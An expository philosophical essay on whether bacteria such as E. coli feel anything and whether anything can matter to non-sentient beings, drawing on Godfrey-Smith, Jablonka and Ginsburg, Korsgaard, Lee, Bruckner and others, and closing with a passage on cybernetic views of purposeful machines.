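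Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, apply the method to consciousness. They list eight capacities that they think are jointly enough for it, including selective attention, an evaluative system, and the ability to distinguish oneself from the world. The capacity that they think requires all eight is unlimited associative learning, which has five features. A dog could show each of them, but *E. coli*, as far as anyone knows, shows none:

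| Feature | What a dog might do | What *E. coli* does |
|---|---|---|
| Compound stimuli | Learn that a bell and a light together mean food, though neither does alone | Combines the signals from its receptors into one |
| Novel stimuli | Learn about a sound that meant nothing to it before | Responds only to what its receptors already detect |
| Second-order conditioning | Learn that a light predicts a bell that predicts food | Shows no convincing evidence of even a first association |
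| Trace conditioning | Connect a sound with food that comes after the sound has stopped | Compares concentrations over four seconds but does not connect two kinds of event |
| Rewritable values | Lose interest in a food that has made it ill | Swims towards galactose even if it cannot use it |

"Unlimited" here means that no animal could learn all the possible associations in its lifetime. If an animal can tell whether each of 40 features is present, there are 2<sup>40</sup> combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, and learning them all at one per second would take nearly 35,000 years. *E. coli* has five kinds of receptor, which allow only 32 combinations of active and inactive receptors. It cannot distinguish all of them, because all five kinds act on the same messenger protein.

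Ginsburg and Jablonka need a demanding marker of consciousness because simpler learning can happen unconsciously. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, Jonathan Birch's review of their 2019 book, cites fear conditioning as evidence that people can learn about stimuli they do not consciously perceive.

The argument so far doesn't show whether bacteria are conscious, because Birch and colleagues treat unlimited associative learning only as a positive marker. In their view, an animal that has it is conscious, but an animal without it may be too. They add that even a panpsychist could accept that the eight capacities are enough for consciousness.

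Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, make the stronger claim that minimal experience consists in the interacting brain processes behind capacities like these. If so, a bacterium cannot feel. They think consciousness introduced a new kind of goal. Earlier organisms had needs and acted to meet them, but conscious animals also try to satisfy the needs they feel, and they learn what predicts that satisfaction. Their model includes a dedicated evaluation system that can give any combination of inputs a positive or negative value and update it as conditions change.

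This is the most detailed account of what bacteria lack, but it needs more support for the step from saying that these capacities are enough for consciousness to saying that they are what consciousness is. Thompson cites Christopher Masciari and Peter Carruthers's objection that most theorists accept that the capacities accompany consciousness but do not agree that they constitute it. A biopsychist can say that the list describes sophisticated cognition in creatures that also happen to feel. Someone in severe pain may be temporarily unable to learn anything but still feel the pain. Jablonka and Ginsburg can answer that she still has the kind of brain that makes such learning possible. That is true, but it does not show that her pain depends on having such a brain.

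### Degrees of feeling

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2021) argues in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* that experience evolved gradually, as other complex traits do, so there must have been creatures in which it was only partly present. This may seem to support the biopsychist, because simple forms of sensing and responding go back to the first cells, and perhaps a trace of feeling does too.

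He gives two reasons why it need not. First, a trait can evolve gradually and still evolve late. If experience depends on something like working memory, it could have developed by small steps only among vertebrates. Second, saying that a property comes in degrees does not by itself put more things in the category, just as saying that height comes in degrees does not make more people tall.

Height is an awkward example, though, because even the shortest person has some height, and biopsychism requires only that bacteria have some feeling. Daybreak is a better example because it comes gradually, but at midnight it hasn't begun at all. Gradualism is therefore consistent with bacteria having no feeling, but anyone who wants to deny that they feel needs another reason.

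In *Metazoa* (2020), Godfrey-Smith said this question was his biggest recurring uncertainty while writing the book. He decided against attributing feeling to bacteria because, given their behaviour and the mechanisms behind it, feeling "just seems to not be part of the picture". Thompson, who quotes the passage, objects that this only reports how bacteria look to Godfrey-Smith. They look different to Thompson, but neither man's impression is strong evidence.

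Godfrey-Smith (2024), in *Inferring Consciousness in Phylogenetically Distant Organisms*, offers a better proposal, tying felt experience to nervous systems that combine network interactions with large-scale dynamic patterns, such as the rhythms of electrical activity that spread across a brain. He isn't simply trying to keep the category small, since Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, had already argued that experience is more widespread than it is on many rival views.

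But large-scale patterns also occur inside bacteria. In *E. coli*, the Min proteins sweep from one end of the cell to the other and back about once a minute, which helps the cell divide in the middle. Godfrey-Smith can reply that this pattern plays no part in how the cell perceives or steers. That seems right, but then a pattern must be involved in sensing and acting in some particular way to produce feeling, and nobody has yet shown which way that is.

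### Learning from consequences

Godfrey-Smith (2017), in *Animal Evolution and Subjective Experience*, also asks whether the features that matter to experience always occur together. An animal might have rich senses but little feeling of good and bad, or the reverse. He links the feeling of good and bad to instrumental learning, in which an animal repeats an action because it turned out well before. A rat that gets food by pressing a lever will press it more often. Its ancestors never encountered levers, so selection cannot have built in the response. The rat has to register that the result was good and adjust its later behaviour to match. Pleasure would be useful for this kind of learning in a way it would not be for a reflex.

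*E. coli* does something that looks similar whenever it extends a run because conditions are improving. But four seconds later the cell has no record of the run and is no more inclined to try that direction again, whereas the rat has a new habit. This difference is a good reason to think that a bacterium has no use for pleasure as a means of learning. It's a weaker reason to think that it feels no pleasure, because a creature could enjoy something without learning from it.

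Veit (2022) puts pleasure and displeasure at the core and origin of consciousness. He thinks that animals able to move in many ways needed a common currency for comparing very different things, such as food and danger. But *E. coli* already has one. Its receptors for attractants and repellents all change the amount of phosphate-carrying CheY, and that one quantity determines how the cell trades them off. So either a common currency does not require feeling, or bacteria feel. To avoid concluding that bacteria feel, Veit needs to say what else the animals had.

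### Responses that moved inside

In *A History of the Mind* (1992), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey set out an account of sensation that begins with creatures like amoebae, and he developed it in later books. At first, these organisms only responded to a stimulus where it touched their surface, for example by pulling away from salt. Humphrey thinks they felt nothing at this stage.

Some descendants later had a central system that sent out commands for these responses. Knowing what was happening at the body's surface became useful, and they could find out by monitoring the commands. A command to recoil at a certain spot is a good sign that something harmful is touching it. In time the outward responses stopped being useful, but the commands were still worth monitoring. So natural selection kept the commands and redirected them, until they acted on the brain's map of the body instead of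 the body itself. There they could feed back on themselves and outlast the stimulus. Humphrey thinks we experience these loops as sensations.

If sensations descend from acts of accepting or rejecting, that would explain why they have a positive or negative side from the start. It would also explain why a pain seems to be in a particular part of the body, to belong to the person feeling it, and to be happening now, since all of this is also true of actions. In *Sentience* (2022), Humphrey argues that only mammals and birds have the right kind of brain for feeling. In *E. coli*, the command to act still goes to the motors, and the cell has no map of its body for the command to act on instead.

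The account depends heavily on its last step. Many loops in the nervous system, such as the one that adjusts pupil size, produce no sensation. Humphrey can say that a loop has to involve the map of the body and last long enough, but he must then explain why such a loop is felt when the others are not. His history also relies on each change being useful. *Consciousness at sea* quotes him as an example of the assumption that consciousness must have brought an advantage, and warns that it could have been a by-product of selection for something else.

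### When a signal is unpleasant

Some philosophers ask the narrower question of what makes an unpleasant experience unpleasant. Evaluativists such as David Bain and Michael Tye argue that the experience represents something in the body as bad for the one who has it. On their view, a burn hurts because the experience represents the damage as bad. Imperativists such as Colin Klein and Manolo Martínez compare pain to a command, such as to protect an ankle or to stop whatever is happening to it.

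Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025), in *The value of consciousness*, combine the two ideas. On their view, hunger both describes the body's state as bad and directs the animal to find food. Millikan (1995) called signals that do both "pushmi-pullyu representations", after Doctor Dolittle's two-headed animal, and her theory allows even very simple organisms to have them.

*E. coli* plausibly has a signal that both tracks its conditions and directs its behavior. The amount of phosphate-carrying CheY rises when the cell's surroundings are getting worse, and this makes the cell change direction. On the selection account, both roles are part of the signal's function. We could express its content as "things are getting worse, so turn". The signal can be wrong, since it also rises when a cell leaves a chemical that wasn't benefiting it. If unpleasantness were just a signal of this kind, *E.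 coli* would have an unpleasant experience every time it swam away from serine.

An evaluativist could object that this signal is about the surroundings and does not represent anything as bad for the cell. This objection applies to ordinary chemotaxis but not to energy taxis, where receptors respond to the cell's own condition. Defenders of these theories therefore need another requirement to exclude energy taxis.

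The simplest additional requirement is that the signal must already be an experience. Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward's 2019 version of the command theory includes this requirement, because the command refers to the experience itself. Many of these philosophers want to explain only why some experiences are unpleasant, so they can fairly assume that experiences exist. But because their theories start from that assumption, they can't help us decide whether a cell has experiences.

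In *Ten Problems of Consciousness* (1995), Tye argues that a state is an experience only if it is "poised" to affect beliefs and desires. Bacteria presumably have no beliefs, so on this view their signals are not experiences. The biopsychist's best reply is that Tye has described how a feeling can influence thought, and that a creature that cannot think might still feel.

Moncoucy and colleagues require other systems in the organism that can use the signal, and also "meta-sensitivity", sensitivity to one's own first-order states. They illustrate the first requirement with someone who touches a hot stove and whose hand jerks away before she feels pain. The reflex protects her this time, but without the pain she would not learn why she should avoid the stove in future. They also discuss pain asymbolia, in which people can say where they are injured but do not care about it, which shows that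 even in people, registering damage is different from minding it.

*E. coli* meets both requirements in a weak sense. Its motors use the CheY signal. CheA also activates CheB, which adjusts the receptors, so the cell is sensitive to its own response as well as to the outside world. Moncoucy and colleagues clearly want more than this, since they deny that thermostats and cameras care about what they register. But if caring is a kind of feeling, requiring it only repeats that the cell must feel. If caring is a further layer of signals, they have to say what kind of layer, because a cell can have layers of signals too. They apply their theory mainly to people and allow that, in principle, processes like these might occur without experience.

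Pain asymbolia is a problem for biopsychists, who think all living things can feel. If a person's brain can register an injury without her finding it unpleasant, then the fact that a bacterium registers harm gives little reason to think the bacterium finds it unpleasant. *Consciousness at sea* raises the related possibility that valence and experience are separate traits. In that case, cells could have had functional valence for some three billion years before any organism felt anything as good or bad.

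### How to check a marker of sentience

Doctors evaluate a test for a disease by trying it on people known to have the disease and people known not to have it. Researchers cannot evaluate a marker of sentience this way, because they have no agreed list of which beings feel.

Suppose two researchers agree on every observation from a test of 100 species, including that 20 show unlimited associative learning. One assumes that 25 of the species are sentient, including those 20. By her count, this marker detects 80% of the sentient species and gives no false positives. The other assumes that all 100 are sentient. By his count, it detects only 20%, and he cannot calculate a false positive rate because he has no non-sentient species to test.

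Heather Browning and Walter Veit raised this problem against unlimited associative learning in 2021, in a passage that Thompson quotes. They point out that even experiments on people might not help, because if volunteers managed this kind of learning with stimuli they never consciously saw, its defenders could still say that only a creature with the brain of a conscious being could have done it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes the difficulty as a circle. We need a well-tested theory of consciousness to find out how widespread it is, but to test a theory we have to assume something about how widespread it is.

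Feinberg's brain features and Jablonka and Ginsburg's learning abilities fit the animals that these researchers already thought were conscious, which weakens the case against feeling in bacteria. A bacterium's lack of these traits counts against its sentience only if one accepts the theory that sentience requires them.

Biopsychists have at least as much trouble. In *All living organisms are sentient*, Reber, Baluska and Miller (2022) argue that bacteria have valenced experiences, citing learning, memory and communication as evidence. They accept that feelings are available only to the one who has them, but call this "true but irrelevant". It is relevant to their evidence, because to know that bacterial memory is a sign of feeling, someone would have to know that the bacteria with the memory feel something.

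Thompson concludes that there is no compelling reason to prefer either view, and that it is hard to see how any argument could persuade both sides. This is a little too even-handed. People can report what they feel, so researchers can compare what people do consciously with what they do unconsciously. The simple abilities that biopsychists cite, such as detecting something harmful and withdrawing from it, also occur without feeling in people. These abilities are therefore poor evidence that bacteria feel something, though this doesn't show that bacteria feel nothing.

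Even the human evidence has gaps. Godfrey-Smith thinks some of what people feel may be gone before they can remember or report it. If so, experiments that rely on reports will sometimes record a faint feeling as no feeling.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth is more optimistic. *Consciousness at sea* reports his view that researchers can solve the measurement problem the way physicists solved a similar one for temperature. The first people to make thermometers had no true temperatures to check them against. They started from a rough sense of hot and cold, built instruments that mostly agreed with it, and used the instruments to correct their senses. Consciousness researchers could likewise start from human reports and work outwards to similar animals.

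But physicists also had to measure temperatures so low that mercury freezes. They could trust other thermometers at those temperatures because these had agreed with mercury thermometers where both worked. No one has yet found a sign of feeling that researchers can check in people and then look for in bacteria.

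## Whether anything can matter to a being that does not feel

Suppose bacteria feel nothing. A woman with a kidney infection takes ciprofloxacin, and the drug kills a billion *E. coli*. Hardly anyone thinks she did something wrong, but philosophers disagree about why it wasn't wrong and about whether anything bad happened to the bacteria.

A bacterium might have a good, a welfare or a moral claim:

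| What it might have | What that means | In the antibiotic case |
|---|---|---|
| A good | Some conditions help it live or function, and others harm it | The drug is bad for each bacterium |
| A welfare | Its life can go well or badly for it, as a person's can | Each bacterium ends up worse off |
| A moral claim | Others have reason to consider its good for its own sake | The woman has some reason, perhaps a weak one, to spare it |

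If things matter to a bacterium, it has a welfare as well as a good of its own. Many authors use "a good of its own", "interests" and "welfare" interchangeably, which makes it easy to argue that a bacterium has a good of its own and then conclude that it has a welfare.

### Being alive as enough

Biocentrists think that every living thing deserves moral consideration for its own sake. Paul Taylor defended this view in *Respect for Nature* (1986), where he described an organism as "a teleological (goal-directed) centre of life" (quoted in Moosavi, *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*). A bacterium feeds, repairs itself and divides, and we can work out what helps or hinders it without supposing that it is aware of anything. Taylor used the word "interests" only for beings that take an interest in things, so in his terms a bacterium has a good but no interests.

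Taylor knew that having a good does not by itself give something a moral claim. A gardener may know what is good for a weed and see no reason to provide it. He argued that people should respect all living things because humans belong to the same community of life and have no good reason to think themselves superior to its other members. On his view, each bacterium has the same inherent worth as the woman it has infected. She may still take an antibiotic, because he allowed people to kill harmful organisms in self-defence if nothing gentler would work.

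But a litre of pond water contains roughly a billion bacteria, and a child who boils some out of curiosity can't claim self-defence. If each bacterium has the same worth as a person, she needs a strong justification. Most people think she needs none, and Taylor's argument gives them little reason to change their minds. Someone can accept that humans are one species among many and still think that only beings that feel can be wronged.

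In "On Being Morally Considerable" (1978), Kenneth Goodpaster made the more modest claim that being alive is enough to deserve some consideration. He treated how much as a separate question. He accepted that nobody could live while fully respecting all life, citing defence against microscopic attackers as an example. So on his view the bacteria count for something, but the woman can count for much more.

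He argued that pleasure and pain evolved because they help animals stay alive, so it would be odd to care about feeling and ignore the life it serves. This doesn't follow. Parents might have a child because they want help on their farm, but that wouldn't make the farm matter more than the child. Similarly, feeling may have evolved because it helps animals survive and still be the reason survival matters to anyone.

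### Jonas on purpose as a value

Jonas thought that metabolism gives an organism an interest in its own existence, and he built an ethics on this idea in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). The Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* explains the argument. Jonas sees an organism's effort to stay alive as a kind of "no" to not existing, and he thinks a world with such efforts is infinitely better than one without purposes. He concludes that purposive beings ought to exist, and that this "ought-to-be" becomes an "ought-to-do" when people have the power to protect or destroy them. His model is a newborn baby, whose need places a demand on its parents whether or not they agreed to it.

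In this book Jonas does not make purpose depend on consciousness, so his argument could apply to bacteria that feel nothing. That is hard to reconcile with his 1991 lecture, in which he said that something can be worthwhile only to a being that feels.

Even if purpose in nature is valuable, it may not be valuable *for* the bacterium. If a fire destroys a great painting, the world has lost something, but the painting is no worse off. Jonas's argument could at most show that the death of the bacteria is a loss to the world in this way. His example of the newborn doesn't help, because a newborn both has needs and feels, and the example can't show which of these creates the demand on its parents.

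Jonas would let the woman take her antibiotic. He accepted that organisms live by using other organisms, and he mainly wanted to stop people from using technology to ruin the living world or humanity's future in it. Killing a billion *E. coli* poses no such threat, although sterilising the oceans would.

### The artefact argument

In the philosophy of the environment, it has long been common to say that organisms have a good of their own and artefacts do not. Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, calls this a "central dogma" of the field. Basl and Sandler, in *The good of non-sentient entities*, argue that the line does not hold. They start from the selection account, on which a part's purpose comes from the effects that explain why it is there:

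1. If a thing's parts are there because of what they do, the thing is directed at goals.
2. If a thing is directed at goals, whatever helps it reach them is good for it.
3. A bacterium's parts are there because natural selection favoured what they do.
4. A thermostat's parts are there because designers wanted what they do.
5. So if this is why a bacterium has a good of its own, a thermostat has one too.

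Basl and Sandler came to this problem through synthetic biology. Engineers have altered bacteria to make an ingredient of the malaria drug artemisinin, so these cells are partly artefacts. Starving one of them seems as bad for it as starvation is for an ordinary bacterium. If so, human design doesn't take away an organism's good, and anyone who denies that a thermostat has a good needs a reason other than its having been designed.

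Basl and Sandler consider several reasons why things might be good or bad for an organism but not for a thermostat. Saying that the thermostat isn't alive just restates the difference, unless someone explains why life matters here. Self-regulation doesn't distinguish organisms from artefacts, because a computer speeds up its fan when it gets hot. The fact that people make artefacts for their own use doesn't settle the question either, since growers bred blueberry bushes to produce more fruit, and alkaline soil is still bad for the bushes. Nor is it enough that an artefact's goals come from someone else's intentions, since parents can steer a child towards music and her ambition to be a musician is still her own.

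They conclude that artefacts have a good of their own. If humans died out, they say, rust would still be bad for the cars left behind. But they deny that this by itself gives anyone a duty to artefacts. According to Moosavi, Basl went further in 2019 and argued that such goods generally have no moral importance, whether they belong to artefacts or to organisms that feel nothing. On that view, the antibiotic is bad for a billion bacteria but wrongs none of them, just as a software fault that permanently disabled a billion thermostats would be bad for the thermostats without wronging them.

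### Replies for defenders of life

Someone who thinks only living things have a good of their own could say that such a good comes only from natural selection, as Gary Varner did in 1998. But it is hard to see why the kind of selection should matter. This criterion also may not exclude everything non-living, because some clay crystals copy themselves and may undergo natural selection, and nobody thinks they can be harmed.

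Taylor instead called a machine's goals derivative and an organism's goals original. Basl and Sandler's examples of the bushes and the young musician are a problem for this distinction if "derivative" describes where the goals came from. Moosavi thinks it should describe who benefits. A car carries passengers, makes noise and pollutes the air, but we count only carrying passengers as its function because only that is useful to us. The benefit of a working car therefore goes to people. A sheep's heart would still have a function if nobody wanted wool or meat, so Moosavi concludes that the sheep itself must benefit. The same reasoning applies to a bacterium's membrane.

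This is the best defence of Taylor's distinction, and also explains why a heart has a function without having a good of its own. But it depends on the premise that every function has a beneficiary. Moosavi accepts that this premise is controversial, and says that philosophers of biology can defend it without mentioning the moral status of bacteria. Even so, someone who doubts that anything benefits a bacterium can say that its membrane has a function only in the weaker sense that it explains how the cell persists, without benefiting anything.

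The remaining option is to give up the selection account and use the organizational one, on which a cell has norms because its activity makes the parts that carry out that activity. This excludes a thermostat, which doesn't make its own parts. Moosavi objects that a loop of causes does not make anything good, and takes an example from Justin Garson. A panic attack makes a person watch her body anxiously for signs of another, which makes another more likely. Panic disorder keeps itself going in this way, but we don't think whatever prolongs it is a benefit.

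An organizational theorist can reply that a cell builds its own body and panic disorder doesn't. This real difference seems enough to justify saying that an antibiotic is bad for a bacterium in a way that a software fault isn't bad for a thermostat. It is less clear that building a body gives the cell a welfare.

Dussault, in *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities*, discusses a challenge to this step from the philosopher Wayne Sumner, who distinguished being a good example of one's kind from being well off. An athlete can be in perfect physical condition and have a miserable life. If people can function well without being well off, showing that a bacterium functions well does not show that it has a welfare at all.

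### Wanting and suffering

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in "The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations" (1974) that only beings with interests can have rights, because a right exists to protect someone's interests. In his view, interests are made up of wants and aims. The Taj Mahal has neither, so we can preserve it, but not for its own sake. He thought wanting something requires at least rudimentary awareness or belief, so plants have no interests even though they have needs.

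Feinberg weakened his case by describing the relevant kind of striving very broadly. His list includes unconscious drives and natural directions of growth as well as conscious wishes, and Goodpaster pointed out that plants therefore seem to qualify. A bacterium swimming towards sugar would qualify at least as easily. To exclude it, Feinberg has to require awareness, but then his case depends mostly on that requirement, and he needs a separate argument for it.

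In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer explicitly bases interests on awareness, arguing that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have any interests. He says it would be nonsense to claim that kicking a stone along the road is against its interests, whereas a mouse has an interest in not being kicked because it will suffer.

The stone is too easy a case, since it needs nothing. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer argues that talk of a plant seeking its own good is also metaphorical, and that we might as well say that the good of a guided missile is to blow itself up. The missile is a good objection to the view that reaching a goal is always good for the thing that has it. It is less effective against the organizational account, because a bacterium's activities usually keep it alive, while the missile's goal does nothing to keep the missile in existence.

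For Singer, the billion bacteria don't count at all. The woman should think about her own health and about anyone else who could suffer from her decision.

### Lee on who has a welfare

Singer mostly takes it as obvious that interests require feeling. Lee (2025) tries to explain why in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*. He separates what makes a life go better, such as pleasure or friendship, from what makes it possible for a thing's life to go better at all. He argues that the second is consciousness, meaning that there is something it feels like to be that thing. He means the capacity for consciousness, so the patient under anaesthetic still has a welfare while she feels nothing.

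On Lee's view, a bacterium that feels nothing has no welfare, which is different from having a welfare of zero. He illustrates the difference with electric charge: a photon has a charge of zero, while the number three has no charge at all. He also imagines a creature that can experience only grey and never finds it pleasant or unpleasant. This creature does have a welfare, of exactly zero, because its life is better than constant torment and worse than constant bliss.

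This affects how we add things up. Give the woman a welfare of 80 on some scale. If the bacteria each have a welfare of zero, the average welfare of everyone in the story is

$$\frac{80+10^{9}\times 0}{10^{9}+1}\approx 0.00000008,$$

but if they have no welfare, the average is 80. Killing the bacteria would hugely raise the average in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second. Few people would cite the average to justify the antibiotic, so leaving the bacteria out seems right. But on Lee's theory, they would all have to go back in if it turned out that each experienced so much as a faint grey.

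Lee's main argument is that questions about welfare make sense for conscious beings and sound absurd for everything else. It is odd to ask whether a houseplant has a life worth living, or whether you are doing better than McDonald's. This is some evidence for his view, but he has picked questions that favor it. People ordinarily ask whether a houseplant is doing better than it was last month. Lee would say that "doing better" has a different sense here, and he may be right, but a biocentrist can reply that the houseplant has a simpler form of the same welfare.

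Lee also argues against people who think that plants have a welfare because they can flourish. A liver can be in good or bad condition, a beehive can thrive, and it is in a corporation's interest to raise its revenue. If flourishing is enough for welfare, all three have one. If only organisms qualify, bacteria still have a welfare, and Lee thinks it plausible that they don't. The liver and the corporation are a problem for biocentrists. But Lee can't use the bacteria example to persuade someone who is still unsure whether bacteria have a welfare, because it assumes that they don't.

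Lee also shows that a bacterium could have wants and still have no welfare. Suppose that wanting something is just being disposed to pursue it, so that *E. coli* wants sugar. One can still consistently hold that only conscious beings benefit from getting what they want. Lee compares welfare to weight, which depends on an object's mass but also requires gravity. Just as an object far from any planet has mass but no weight, a bacterium might get what it wants without being any better off. Lee doesn't hold this view himself, but because it is consistent, proving that cells have wants would not settle whether they have a welfare.

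### Korsgaard on functional and final goods

Lee explains who has a welfare but says little about how welfare relates to biological need. Christine Korsgaard connects the two in *Fellow Creatures* (2018). She starts from the claim that nothing is good or important unless it is good for someone or important to someone. In *Reply to MacLean, Schapiro, and Wallace*, she adds that there is no neutral point of view from which to rank the beings to whom things can matter. Sebo (2019) explains in *Review of Fellow Creatures* that humans may be more important than other animals to humans, but not to the other animals.

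Korsgaard then borrows from Aristotle to distinguish two kinds of good, functional and final. A thing's functional good is whatever helps it perform its function, as sharpening does for a knife. On her Aristotelian view, an organism's function is to keep itself alive and reproduce, so sugar is functionally good for a bacterium and ciprofloxacin is functionally bad for it. A final good is worth having or doing for its own sake, and is the kind of good a being can aim at.

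Korsgaard thinks that final goods came into the world with animals. By "animal" she means roughly a conscious organism that gets around by perceiving things as attractive or threatening, which differs from a biologist's definition. A dog needs food, as a bacterium does, but the dog also experiences its need as hunger and the food as something to go after. This is part of how a dog functions, since a dog that never felt hungry would probably starve. The dog therefore experiences what is functionally good for it as good, and on her account that functional good becomes a final good.

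A final good need not be something the animal notices. An undetected tumour is bad for a dog, even if the dog hasn't felt anything yet, because it damages a creature that experiences its own condition. A tumour in a plant, or an antibiotic in a bacterium, damages something that has no such experience.

This account is attractive because the dog cares about roughly the things it already needed, so feeling doesn't introduce an entirely new set of values. The account also explains why "good for" seems to mean something similar for bacteria and for people, even if only people and other animals have a welfare.

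Sebo describes a functional good as one set by an external standard, and a final good as one set by an internal standard. The idea of an external standard fits a knife better than a bacterium, because a knife's function comes from the people who use it, whereas on Korsgaard's own account an organism's function is to maintain itself. If she is right, a bacterium's standard is internal in one way, though the bacterium doesn't experience it.

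Korsgaard writes in *Interacting with Animals* that even a single-celled organism "is drawn to some things, and recoils from others". *E. coli* does this with a signal that tracks whether conditions are improving and changes how it swims. If an organism needed only to guide itself by signals about its own good to have a final good, *E. coli* would plausibly have one, particularly when it steers by its energy supply. Korsgaard's account can therefore exclude bacteria only if it also requires the organism to experience what the signal conveys. The account doesn't specify which organisms meet this condition.

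Korsgaard also argues in *Animal Selves and the Good* that selves can be more or less unified, and that things can therefore be better or worse for animals with more unified selves. A biopsychist might reply that bacteria have very little self. But something has to experience its condition to some extent before we can ask how unified its experience is.

People sometimes enjoy things that damage their health, which is a difficulty for any account that ties final goods closely to biological functioning. Moncoucy and colleagues argue that once animals can feel, they can start to seek experiences for their own sake, as people do when they bungee jump or eat too much. Korsgaard can say that a person's good includes more than survival, but then the experience of functioning well is only part of what makes a person's life go well. This doesn't help show that anything matters to a bacterium, which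 has no experiences to seek.

Korsgaard needs one more step to get from an animal's final good to a moral claim. When people pursue what is good for them, she argues, they treat it as something that others have reason to respect. They do this simply as beings with a final good, and other animals have one too, so people should extend the same respect to every such being. As Godfrey-Smith (2021) explains in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, this doesn't require people to care about an animal's projects as much as their own, but they should not interfere without good reason. He objects mainly to the moves that Korsgaard takes from Kant, not to their extension to animals. One can doubt the first move, since someone could pursue her own ends without claiming that anyone else should respect them.

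On Korsgaard's account, the antibiotic is functionally bad for each bacterium but not finally bad for it, while the woman's recovery is finally good for her. Things can therefore be good or bad for the bacteria, but this gives them no moral claim. Korsgaard doesn't need to say that the woman is more important than a bacterium, because a bacterium has no point of view to compare with hers.

### A welfare without feeling

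Bruckner (2025), in *Welfare Subjects and Autopoiesis*, seeks a middle position between requiring feeling for welfare and granting welfare to car engines. He argues that anything that produces and maintains itself, and adjusts to its surroundings as it does so, has a welfare. He distinguishes having an interest in something from being interested in it. A deer has an interest in its fat reserves before winter, though it presumably never thinks about them. His main examples of things with interests but no feeling are plants, such as beans that grow thicker stems in windy places. Bacteria seem to meet his condition too.

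The deer does little to support his argument, because it feels other things, and those feelings could be what gives it a welfare. The plants are better examples, but they don't settle the disagreement. Everyone accepts that a thick stem helps a bean plant in the wind, but the plant's growth doesn't establish that this matters to the plant.

Bruckner also says that something matters to a self-producing thing because that thing pursues or avoids it. The antibiotic is a problem for this view because *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* moves towards ciprofloxacin, so the drug would matter to it as something good. He could avoid this by making the drug's value depend on whether it helps the cell keep itself going, but then he would have to give up his claim that the cell's pursuits and avoidances determine what matters to it.

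Bruckner's most interesting argument is about people who cannot feel. Many of us think that someone in a coma still has a welfare, and so does someone born with a brain disorder so severe that she will never be conscious. Those who think welfare requires feeling can appeal to what the first person used to feel and what the second would have felt if she had developed normally. Bruckner replies that if people who feel nothing can have a welfare, they must share something other than feeling, and he suggests it is self-production. But *E. coli* also produces itself, and few people worry about someone in a coma for a reason that would apply equally to *E. coli*. Her past, possible recovery or relationships seem more relevant.

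Delon's *Agential value* defends a different middle position, that any agent has a welfare and a moral claim, even if it feels nothing. Whether this includes bacteria depends on what agency requires. If running and tumbling towards sugar is enough, the woman's drug kills a billion agents. If an agent has to form intentions or choose between ends, the bacteria probably have no claim on this view either.

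### A billion weak reasons

Bruckner expects people to object that his view would make it wrong to mow a lawn. He doubts that a being's welfare always gives others a moral reason to protect it. A successful robbery may be good for the robber, but it isn't obvious that anyone has a reason to help him. He adds that any moral reasons plants do give us may be extremely weak.

This works for one houseplant, but bacteria come in very large numbers. Let the woman's recovery count as 1, and let each bacterium's survival count as *w*. If we can add such reasons together, she should take the antibiotic only if

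$$10^{9}\times w<1,$$

so each bacterium must count for less than a billionth as much as her recovery. An antibiotic taken by mouth can also kill a large share of the trillions of bacteria in her gut. If it killed a trillion of them, *w* would have to be below a trillionth. We could choose a value that small, but we would be choosing it to get the answer we wanted.

Bruckner explains the small value with Gwen Bradford's argument that a good is worth much more when the one who has it is conscious of it. If someone spends her life trying to build a company worth $10 million and it reaches that value only after she dies, the achievement is worth something to her but far less than if she had lived to see it. This seems plausible, but she once cared about the company. The example shows that a good may keep a little value after someone stops being aware of it, but it only weakly supports the idea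 that a good has any value for a being that was never aware of anything.

One could also deny that weak reasons add up. Many people think that preventing mild headaches, however many, would not justify letting someone die. Someone who takes this view of bacteria can still claim that each one counts for something, but it is then hard to say how this claim should affect anyone's decision about whether to take an antibiotic.

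### Valuing microbes for other reasons

People can have good reasons to protect bacteria without thinking that bacteria have a welfare. In *On the values of microbes*, Bossert and Höll (2025) examine the values people attach to microbes, concentrating on instrumental values, which come from what microbes do for others, and relational values, which come from people's relationships with them. The values they list include direct use, support for life and ecosystems, scientific value, religious or spiritual value, aesthetic value and existence value, which people place on the mere fact that something exists. Their example of aesthetic value is visual art and poetry that people make together with microorganisms. They think values like these could form the basis of an ethics of microbes.

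The woman with the infection has reasons of this kind to be careful with antibiotics. Some of her gut bacteria help her digest food, and ciprofloxacin may kill them along with the *E. coli* in her kidney. Using the drug when she doesn't need it also gives resistant bacteria an advantage, so the drug may not work for the next patient. These reasons are much stronger than any Bruckner could find in the good of a single bacterium, and they would be just as strong if nothing mattered to any of the billion cells.

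## Whether goals give machines anything at stake

A homing torpedo corrects its course whenever it strays, much as a bacterium turns when conditions get worse. Hans Jonas thought the resemblance was superficial because only the bacterium has something to lose. If he was right, pursuing a goal is not enough for anything to matter to a machine, though a machine that could lose something might be different.

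### Jonas and the torpedo

Jonas was replying to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, which took shape in the 1940s. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that some machines are "intrinsically purposeful". They excluded clocks, which serve a purpose but do not move toward any final state, and guns, which can be fired at random. They included target-seeking torpedoes because signals from the target keep correcting the torpedo's course. They called this negative feedback, in which the machine responds to the gap between its present state and the goal by acting to close it. They described an amoeba in similar terms, but said it only follows a stimulus, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be.

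"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) deliberately leaves out what is inside an object and examines only how its outputs relate to its inputs. It defines behaviour as "purposeful" if it may be interpreted as directed at a goal. In that sense a target-seeking torpedo plainly has a purpose, and so does *E. coli*.

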